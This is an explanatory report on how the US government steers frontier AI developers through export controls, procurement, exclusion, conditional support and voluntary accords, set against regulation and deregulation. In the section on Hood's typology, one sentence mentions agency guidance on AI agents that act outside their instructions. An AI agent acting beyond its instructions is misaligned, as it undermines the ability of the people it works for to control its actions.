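# Government policy instruments toward frontier AI developers: restriction, procurement and conditional support

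## Frontier AI developers and what governments can do to them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. A model is a program produced by training rather than written line by line. Engineers run very large quantities of text, images and code through specialised chips, and the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program can do useful work. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a report by Harris and Cho for the research service of the US Congress, defines frontier models as the most advanced general-purpose models, which can serve many different applications.

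Governments want frontier AI developers to supply models for military and civilian staff, give them some say over who else gets those models, invest domestically, and provide evidence that new models are safe before public release. A legislature can pass a law to get these things, but in 2025 and 2026 the US government more often used narrower measures. It bought from one company and refused to buy from another, limited who could use a particular model, offered land, or asked chief executives to sign a pledge. Scholars of public administration call each of these a policy instrument, meaning any means by which a government tries to change what someone does. An instrument needs leverage to work, and governments' leverage over frontier developers comes from what the companies cannot do without.

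### What a developer depends on

Export controls on chips are the clearest example of government power over frontier AI developers. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced processors, and Nvidia, an American company, is the leading maker of them. A government that can forbid their export can therefore partly decide which foreign companies are able to compete. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that by 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had shipped by then. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from getting around its controls by renting time on restricted chips in data centres abroad. The controls have mostly protected American developers, since they restrict their competitors.

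Capital matters because developers commit money to computing power years before they earn it back. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. By comparison, the contracts that the Pentagon signed with four AI companies, including Anthropic, in July 2025 each had a ceiling of $200 million, less than a two-thousandth of that sum. The comparison is rough because it sets income against spending, but it suggests that a government that wants to hurt a developer by refusing to buy from it also has to influence the company's other customers and the investors who finance its computing commitments.

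Data centres, which house the chips used to train and run AI models, need electricity and land. Both often require a public body's consent, and sometimes the state owns the land. A US order of January 2025 opened Defense and Energy department sites to data centre builders, with fast access to clean power. In return, the builders had to buy an "appropriate share" of American-made semiconductors, according to the *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* from the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that data centre construction elsewhere has provoked local opposition from voters of both parties. Companies that expect disputes over county permits therefore have reason to value federal sites.

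A government can buy from an AI developer and can also restrict who else may do so. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law (Felt and Pan 2026, *Governance of AI*), so an American company can ordinarily release a model without government permission. The government can still use older powers to restrict a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted two of Anthropic's models using export controls, which require government permission before a technology reaches foreigners. It lifted the controls eighteen days later.

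### What governments depend on

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a government regulates companies on which it also relies for its own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. The figure people usually quote for this reliance comes from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets the rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI. Its inventory, last updated on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, including software that summarises clinical data.

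The number of federal AI uses is too high in some ways and too low in others as a measure of dependence on frontier developers. It includes plans, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts only 1,818 uses, about half, that had reached at least the pilot stage. It also covers every sort of AI, including network monitoring and software for small satellites. Government Executive found that 102 uses relied on Microsoft's Copilot assistant and 25 on Anthropic's Claude. The five agencies with the most uses account for 1,893, more than half, which fits the finding in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that a handful of large agencies account for most adoption. Sources also differ on the growth rate. Government Executive's figures give a rise of 105%, whereas Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI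 Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, put it at 70%. Their figure implies a starting point of about 2,100, presumably from a later version of the previous list.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts national security systems and the intelligence agencies from the inventory, and reliance on frontier models looks deepest there. Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude in defence and security agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon still wanted Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity after excluding the company from its supply chain. Seventeen former national security officials cited this as a cost of the exclusion in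 a court filing of 20 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They wanted the court to reconsider its ruling against Anthropic, so they had reason to stress the cost.

The economy also ties the government to AI developers. Rugaber and colleagues credit data centre investment with speeding up American growth and raising share prices, which gives any president a motive to keep construction going.

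Leverage in a dispute between the government and an AI developer depends on what substitutes each side has. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from eight companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems. Anthropic was not one of them, so the government could lose a developer and still have frontier models. Anthropic had private customers, and Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude after the government acted against the company. The balance would be different if the government fell out with every frontier developer at once, or if it cut one developer off from chips, power and foreign sales together, but neither has happened.

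### Two ways of sorting the instruments

In *Tools of Government*, the British scholar Christopher Hood (1983) sorted government instruments by the resource each one draws on. *Christopher Hood*, a memoir by Page and McLean (2025), describes four such resources. Nodality is, roughly, the government's ability to give and receive information. Authority is the power to issue binding instructions and demand answers. Treasure is the ability to buy and finance. Organisation is the government's own staff, whom it can direct.

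Hood thought that a government can use each resource both as an "effector", to change something in the world, and as a "detector", to learn what is going on there. Three federal agencies used nodality as an effector in October 2026, when they recommended ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. OMB's inventory is a detector, and so is the government's testing of new models before release. The White House finished the voluntary framework for that testing in August 2026 but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not published it in September.

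The Swedish political scientist Evert Vedung sorted policy instruments by how much force they put on the target. His scheme, published in 1998 and summarised by Olejniczak, Kupiec and Wojtowicz (2025) in *Typology of Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons*, has three classes. The stick is an authoritative rule or directive. The carrot is money, or services in kind, that a government provides on conditions. The target can refuse a carrot, unlike a stick. The sermon is information, argument and moral appeal. Vedung called the stick "regulation", using the word more broadly than lawyers do, to cover directives as well as general rules.

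The table below classifies the main instruments. Exclusion, a restriction that shuts a company out of government purchasing, has its own row because it doesn't fit neatly into either scheme.

| Instrument | Hood's resource | Vedung's class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Authority | Stick | Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
| Exclusion | Authority, used to withhold treasure | Withdrawn carrot, or stick | Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, 2026 |
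| Procurement | Treasure | Carrot | Pentagon contracts with four developers, July 2025 |
| Conditional support | Treasure; organisation where the state lends its own sites | Carrot | Federal land for data centres, January 2025 |
| Voluntary agreement | Nodality | Sermon | White House accord, September 2026 |

*Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research* (Capano and Engeli 2022), which compares five such typologies, treats the withdrawal of a carrot as an economic means. On that reading, a government that only stops buying a developer's product has withdrawn a carrot. If it also tells its contractors to remove the product from their own work, the measure is much closer to a stick, because companies with no part in the dispute must comply or lose their contracts.

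The White House accord, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits, relies formally on persuasion. It creates no new legal duty, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and President Trump called it "morally binding". But the administration also controlled export licences, defence contracts and federal land, and the executives probably had this in mind when they signed. Olejniczak and colleagues note that governments may combine instruments and use them in sequence. The Global Network Initiative's AI scheme has a separate category, "diffuse and informal" intervention, for official pressure without a formal order, including commercial diplomacy and "jaw-boning".

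Page and McLean recall that Hood doubted his classification had much practical use and concluded that it mainly helps people make sense of complexity. It does make the limits of each instrument easier to see. Statutes limit authority, and courts enforce those limits. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk unlawful (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion under a different statute (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*). Treasure gives a government little influence over a company with enough other buyers. Staff and budget limit organisation. The federal centre that tests frontier models has no permanent head and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly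 an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Albanian by 24 Ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*.

### The American agencies and the main events

A few US bodies appear in most of the cases.

- The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, buys AI for the armed forces and can exclude suppliers.
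- The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of other agencies and has arranged their access to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls.
- The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for capability and safety.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and protects government systems; under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models have passed a classified threshold of cyber capability.

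CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, a new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, coordinates the federal government's dealings with AI companies.

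The dates below come from Harris and Cho for the Anthropic dispute up to June 2026, Kelley and Steptoe for the court rulings, Felt and Pan for the OMB memoranda, and Lau and colleagues for the chip decisions and the events of November and December.

- January 2025: A presidential order opens federal sites to AI data centres.
- April 2025: OMB issues two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.
- July 2025: The Pentagon signs contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies.
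- December 2025: The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.
- 27 February 2026: President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth makes the formal determination against Anthropic.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department reportedly imposes export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and lifts them on 30 June.
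- Late August 2026: A federal district court in California rules against the designation.
- 25 September 2026: The federal appeals court in Washington upholds Anthropic's exclusion under a separate statute.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies and the president sign the White House accord.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
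- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department issues an interim rule on remote access to restricted chips.
- Early December 2026: Congress considers adding stricter chip export limits to the annual defence bill.

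## How these instruments differ from regulation and deregulation

Regulation means binding general rules that a government makes under legal authority, by a set procedure, for everyone in a defined class. Deregulation is the formal removal, narrowing or postponement of such rules. A purchase contract or an export order can delay a model for as long as a rule can, but the company has quite different ways of refusing it, appealing against it or outlasting it. Journalists and politicians often blur this distinction by calling any tough treatment of an AI company regulation and any friendly treatment deregulation.

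### Rules on frontier developers, and their removal

The EU AI Act is the broadest regulation of frontier AI developers now in force. Its duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, applied from August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them and deal with copyright compliance, and they have further duties if a model presents "systemic risk" (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A company comes under these duties by offering such a model in the EU, whether or not it agrees to them.

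California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers at DLA Piper who think the main draft in Congress drew on all three states' laws.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft from House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, shows how lawmakers can define a class of companies without naming any. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A frontier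 developer with more than $500 million in revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has the heaviest duties.

Under the GAAIA discussion draft, large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. Licensed auditors would check compliance every six months, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Obernolte's office adds that CAISI would license the auditors and have a budget of $100 million a year, about ten times its current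 budget.

Obernolte and Trahan later moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. The text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines that phrase only as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so much would depend on the Secretary's judgement. Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the developer would probably have to go to court to lift an order. Neither bill is law,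 so neither is regulation yet.

One example of deregulation came on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order. Much of that order guided federal agencies in managing AI's risks, according to Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, so revoking it directly lifted few duties from companies. It did free frontier developers from one scheme, under which the Commerce Department would have collected the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the scheme could have revealed the kind of risk that alarmed the Trump administration in June 2026.

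In the EU, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Frontier developers probably gained less from it than companies that sell hiring software, since the duties on general-purpose models already applied. The postponement also took much more work than the removal of Biden's order in the United States. The EU had to pass a new regulation to amend the old one, while Trump could revoke the order on his first day in office because Biden had issued it without Congress.

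### Five tests

Five questions help to separate regulation and deregulation from the other instruments.

- Legal source: what law allows the government to do this?
- Scope: does the act bind a whole class of companies, or one?
- Refusal: what does a company lose by saying no?
- Procedure: what does the government have to do first?
- Review: who can challenge the act, and who can reverse it?

An act is regulation when it rests on a power to make law, binds a class of parties, penalises those who refuse to comply, follows a set procedure and lasts until a court or a lawmaker removes it. Deregulation should have a similar source and procedure, because it undoes a rule made that way.

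Procedure affects how quickly the government can act, as two cases from June 2026 show. Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page draft on 4 June. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so they split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic by letter, without publishing a proposal or holding a hearing. The controls barred even the company's own foreign employees from using the two models, and Just Security reports that Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer.

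The tests apply to single acts rather than whole agencies, because one agency can take both kinds of action. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to restricted chips covers a whole class of companies, so it counts as regulation by the test of scope, but it is an interim rule, which takes effect before the department has addressed public comments. Statutes can also mix the two. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to one developer, but a general law would set the conditions for it.

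### One duty in five legal forms

The US government could use several instruments to seek access to every new frontier model for 30 days before its public release. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, asks companies to share models voluntarily for up to 30 days, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement, according to a Hoover Institution commentary. The government could also seek the same 30 days through a statute, a purchase contract, a subsidy or an export licence.

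| Form | Legal source | Scope | Cost of refusal | Procedure | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Act of Congress | Every developer above a threshold | Civil penalties | Committees, votes in both houses, the president's signature, then agency rules | Any developer in the class can sue; Congress can amend or repeal |
| Purchase contract | The agency's power to buy | Developers that sell to the agency | Loss of the sale | Tender or negotiation | The seller can bring a contract claim; either side can decline to renew |
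| Subsidy condition | The statute that funds the programme | Developers that take the money | No money, or repayment | Funding notice and agreement | A recipient can argue that the agency went beyond the statute; the agency can change the terms of later rounds |
| Export licence | Export control statute and regulations | Often one company or one model | No foreign users or foreign staff; prosecution for a breach | A letter can be enough | Mostly an appeal to the same department, which can lift the order |
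| Voluntary pledge | None | Developers that sign | No legal penalty | Talks and a signature | Courts have nothing to enforce; either side can walk away |

A statutory 30-day access duty is hypothetical. The FRONTIER Act would impose a milder requirement, that developers publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. If Congress added the access duty with the bill's existing penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, its force would depend on the developer's size. A company at the bill's $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so the fine could take most of its revenue. For a company ten times as large, the maximum fine would be about 7% of revenue, and the company might release early and pay.

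If one of the Pentagon's $200 million contracts included the 30-day duty, a developer could give up the contract, losing at most that amount, and release on its own schedule. Giving up one contract may not be enough if many agencies adopt the same terms, a practice known as regulation by contract, because the terms then work much like a general rule. A subsidy condition is similar, except that the developer may already have spent the money when a dispute begins. The agency also needs a basis in the funding statute for its conditions, whereas a buyer has more freedom to specify what it is buying.

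The export licence is the quickest and probably the harshest of the five. Frontier developers employ foreign nationals and serve customers worldwide, so an order that bars foreigners from using or working on a model can take it off the market. The government could offer a licence in return for 30 days' access, and few companies could refuse. US export control law also exempts these decisions from most of the notice, comment and court review that apply to other federal rules.

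### The order against state AI laws

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (11 December 2025), is harder to classify. Trump wanted to get rid of state AI laws, which is a deregulatory aim, but a president cannot repeal state laws and the order's text does not attempt to. It instead assigns tasks to federal officials.

- The attorney general sets up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
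- The commerce secretary publishes an evaluation within 90 days that identifies "onerous" state laws.
- The Commerce Department cuts off states with such laws from the part of a federal broadband programme, BEAD, that does not pay for building networks, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies consider whether they can make grants conditional on a state's not passing such a law, or on its signing a binding agreement not to enforce one while it receives the money.
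- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission explains when its own ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws.
- White House advisers draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare, among others, those on child safety and on states' own purchases of AI.

On the five tests, the order is mostly litigation and conditional support, aimed at states instead of companies. It rests on the president's authority over his own officials and binds only them, but a state that refuses to go along may lose grants or be sued. The president issued the order without any public procedure. Under its last section it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, though states can still contest what officials do under it. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW in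 *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* that without Congress the president has no independent authority to punish states for laws he dislikes.

Baker Botts's article *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, published on Mondaq, compares the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, which freed airlines from federal control of their prices and routes and barred states from imposing their own controls. It calls the difference "institutional rather than substantive", because Congress passed the airline law, while the executive is trying to reach the same result for AI by itself. The order alone therefore removes no state law. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department first has to refer a state law, the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to grant an injunction.

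The administration has achieved little of this. A year of effort had produced an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The framework, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and to create no new federal body that could write AI rules. Congress has shown little support for overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and in November 2026 Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act's summary so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

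Colorado did narrow its AI law, however. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection clause by compelling discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on an injunction. On 14 May, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC, a privacy group, complains that it drops many safety and testing requirements.

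Formally, Colorado deregulated itself, since its legislature passed the replacement law. It is hard to tell how much the federal government influenced that decision, because the legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025 and xAI had sued before the Justice Department did. The order is best understood as an attempt to make states deregulate, using instruments that are not themselves deregulation.

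### Nelson's argument that regulation has moved

Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study who was acting head of the White House science office under Biden, thinks "deregulation" is the wrong word for American AI policy. Just Security quotes the central claim of her article "The mirage of AI deregulation" (*Science*, January 2026), that the administration's approach is "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement". She explained her reasoning a week later at an online event, transcribed in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026).

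1. Cutting formal rules does not by itself reduce a government's steering of a technology.
2. The administration has cut back the bodies that applied formal rules to AI, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.
3. It also steers AI by other means. It buys stakes in companies such as Intel, controls exports of chips, restricts visas, chooses which research to fund and tries to override state laws.
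4. These means shape what companies build, who builds it and under what limits. The government has therefore moved its power over AI and not given it up.
5. The other means come without public notice, a comment period or judicial review, so the public has less say than it would over formal rules.

Few dispute that the administration cut formal rules. Chen (2026), who makes a parallel argument in *The Big AI State*, lists weaker environmental and permitting requirements for data centres among the cuts. Nelson's claim that the administration intervened by other means is also well supported, and the June letter to Anthropic, sent five months after her article, strengthened it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* had already described measures going "far beyond deregulation" to investment, subsidies and export controls. Nelson's view may reflect her politics, since she served under Biden and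 condemned the repeal of his AI order, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave a similar description when he responded to the letter by writing of a "centralization of control over advanced computation".

Nelson also says that the administration is intervening in AI more aggressively than any administration in a generation has intervened in any policy issue. She offers no measure of this, and it seems hard to check. The word "rearrangement" may also suggest more of a plan than there is. Just Security accepts her description but struggles to find a coherent strategy. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the June letter "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on chips for China at the time.

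Nelson's point about accountability is the most important, but she overstates it. Courts do review some of these acts, as they did Anthropic's designation, and the FTC asked for public comment on its proposed statement about state laws. A fairer claim is that court review usually comes after the damage, covers fewer grounds, and happens only if the affected company is willing to sue a government it depends on. The public does lose its chance to comment in most cases, and Nelson is right to ask who decided on government shareholdings that officials negotiated in private.

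She also uses "regulation" broadly, much as Vedung did. Under the narrower definition, regulation did shrink while other instruments grew. This does little to weaken her argument, which depends on who can see and contest the government's decisions, whatever they are called.

### If the effects are the same

A reader could still doubt that the legal form matters. If a developer holds back a model for 30 days, customers wait just as long and government testers learn just as much whether the delay comes from Congress, a contracting officer or a phone call from the White House. The June letter supports this view. It had a bigger immediate effect on a frontier developer than SB 53 could, because SB 53 gives California no power to recall a model. The letter also came ten days after Trump had asked for voluntary access, so any company deciding whether to volunteer had good reason to take the letter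 into account.

Even when these instruments have the same immediate effect as regulation, they are usually said to differ from it in how easily a developer can exit, how generally they apply and how courts review them. Some of these differences are clearer than others. Contracts and subsidies are generally easier to exit than statutes. A developer can give up a $200 million contract, but it can escape the FRONTIER Act only by staying small or by not training models above the computing threshold. Export orders are no easier to escape than statutes and, if anything, are harder. Anthropic lost the use of two finished models, whereas a statute normally gives a company time to prepare.

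Generality is the better reply, because it shows that the effects are not really equal.

A 30-day wait that applies to every frontier developer doesn't cause any of them to lose ground to another, but one that applies to a single developer gives its rivals a month to win over its customers. Officials who can pick the company can also reward friends and punish critics, and Just Security describes a widespread suspicion that senior officials do so. A general rule makes this harder because it also applies to friends, though lawmakers can define the covered companies narrowly. Hendrix names only five firms that the $500 million threshold would cover: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

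Court review makes little difference to short measures. The Commerce Department lifted its June controls before most lawsuits could have reached a judgment. Review matters more for measures that last months, but the company bears the loss while it waits for a ruling. Anthropic waited almost six months for the August ruling on its designation. Statutes usually have a start date, so a company can sue before the duty applies, as xAI did in Colorado.

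The tests are least useful for pressure that never takes a legal form. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had no opponents in its House committee but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter removed no rule, so it was not deregulation, and it bound no one. Utah still ended the year without a frontier AI law, and the bill's supporters had no decision to challenge in court.

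## Procurement: how buying AI sets rules for those who sell it

Procurement is government purchasing of goods and services under contract. A contract, unlike a phone call from the White House, has terms that a developer can read before accepting them. When enough purchases carry the same terms, the result is regulation by contract. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean for procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the United States now governs military AI this way. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she argues that bilateral deals are a poor way to control what the government does with AI, but she thinks they are very effective at controlling the companies that supply it.

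### How a government buys a model

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman explains that agencies most often buy AI under Part 12 of the FAR, as an ordinary commercial product. The vendor's standard terms then apply by default, including its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. An agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and often asks for more money. Part 15 lets the agency negotiate almost everything, including usage rights and access to data, but it is slow, so agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

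Many agencies order AI from the General Services Administration's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated deals, and accept the terms GSA agreed to instead of negotiating their own. Others switch on AI features, such as Microsoft's Copilot, in software they already license, and would have to reopen the whole licence to change the terms for AI.

An "other transaction" agreement is a contract outside the FAR, which agencies use for research, prototypes and some production. It has no default terms, so the terms depend on what each side can negotiate. The Pentagon signed agreements of this kind with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025.

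A model can also reach the government inside another company's product. Anthropic had its own agreement with the Pentagon, but Claude also ran on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir. In such cases, the developer's rights depend on its agreement with the company selling the product, and those terms may differ from the terms of that company's contract with the government.

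| Route | Where the terms start | What the developer can do about a use it objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase, FAR Part 12 | The vendor's standard terms | Rely on its usage policy, but normally keep supplying while it pursues a claim |
| Negotiated purchase, FAR Part 15 | Whatever the agency and vendor agree | Rely on the negotiated terms, with the same claims process |
| GSA Schedule | GSA's master agreement | Hold the ordering agency to the master agreement, which the agency usually cannot override |
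| Other transaction | Whatever the two sides write | Use only the dispute and exit rights it negotiated |
| Inside another contractor's product | The developer's deal with that contractor | Act against the contractor, since it may have no contract with the government |

Suppose an agency starts using a model to compile files on protesters, and the developer believes the contract forbids it. Under a FAR contract, the developer generally has to keep performing while it brings a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, but the agency can end the contract for its own convenience at any time. If the developer wins, perhaps years later, it usually gets money. Under an other transaction agreement, the developer can stop only if it negotiated that right. So a usage limit may be valid in all five cases without preventing the use.

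### From preference to requirement

The government can impose terms more easily on companies that sell to it. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes three pathways by which an agency's preference becomes a requirement for vendors. The paper is about the voluntary testing of frontier models under Executive Order 14409, but the pathways would work for almost any condition.

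Congress can require by law that agencies buy only products that meet a standard. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use, and vendors had to document how their products conformed. Although the law applied only to federal agencies, other public bodies and large companies began to ask for the same documents, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to keep a separate federal version.

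A president issues an executive order, OMB turns it into a memo, and agencies turn the memo into contract clauses. Agencies can add those clauses quickly through a "deviation", an authorised departure from the purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, began as OMB guidance. It soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon uses to check its contractors' security, has its roots in a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information and is now a contract requirement.

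**Informal terms.** A contracting officer can ask for something in a single purchase even if no statute, regulation or government-wide clause requires it. A main contractor can ask the same of its suppliers, and outsiders may never learn of either request.

Whichever pathway an agency uses, the condition usually takes one of two forms. A floor is a requirement that a bidder must meet to win. A discriminator, as Tillipman calls it, gives bidders that meet the condition a scoring advantage. Suppose one developer's bid earns 80 points, a rival's earns 78, and the agency adds five points for having submitted a model to government testing. If only the rival has done so, it wins by 83 to 80. The losing company will probably take part before the next competition, even though nobody has ordered it to. Once every serious bidder takes part, the agency can make testing a floor with very little downside.

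Buyers also have their own reasons to rely on a central test. Few contracting teams can judge whether a frontier model would be dangerous in a cyberattack, and none wants to have chosen a model that causes one. In March 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform on which agencies try out AI models. Government testing can therefore give a developer a credential that cautious buyers will value, even if the tender doesn't mention it.

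FedRAMP and CMMC are good evidence that voluntary schemes can become binding, but weaker evidence that they usually do, because Tillipman chose them as examples of this change and doesn't count the schemes that faded away. She also notes that contractors narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years. The unbiased-AI rules, which followed her second pathway exactly, became stricter and then much looser within four months.

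Other governments can use the same pathways. The December 2025 order against state AI laws asked for a federal override that would exempt states' own AI purchases, so a state that lost its AI statute could still set conditions as a customer. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set "sovereignty" requirements for cloud providers that sell to the public sector, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. If it passes, requirements written for cloud providers could also bind American developers that reach European agencies through American cloud companies.

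### Flow-down and false certification

Flow-down means passing a government contract's terms from the main contractor to its subcontractors and suppliers. Sometimes the government requires it, as with the Energy Department's 2026 clause on unbiased AI, which flows down to subcontractors at every tier. Even without a requirement, the main contractor has a strong reason to pass the terms on, because it is responsible for the result.

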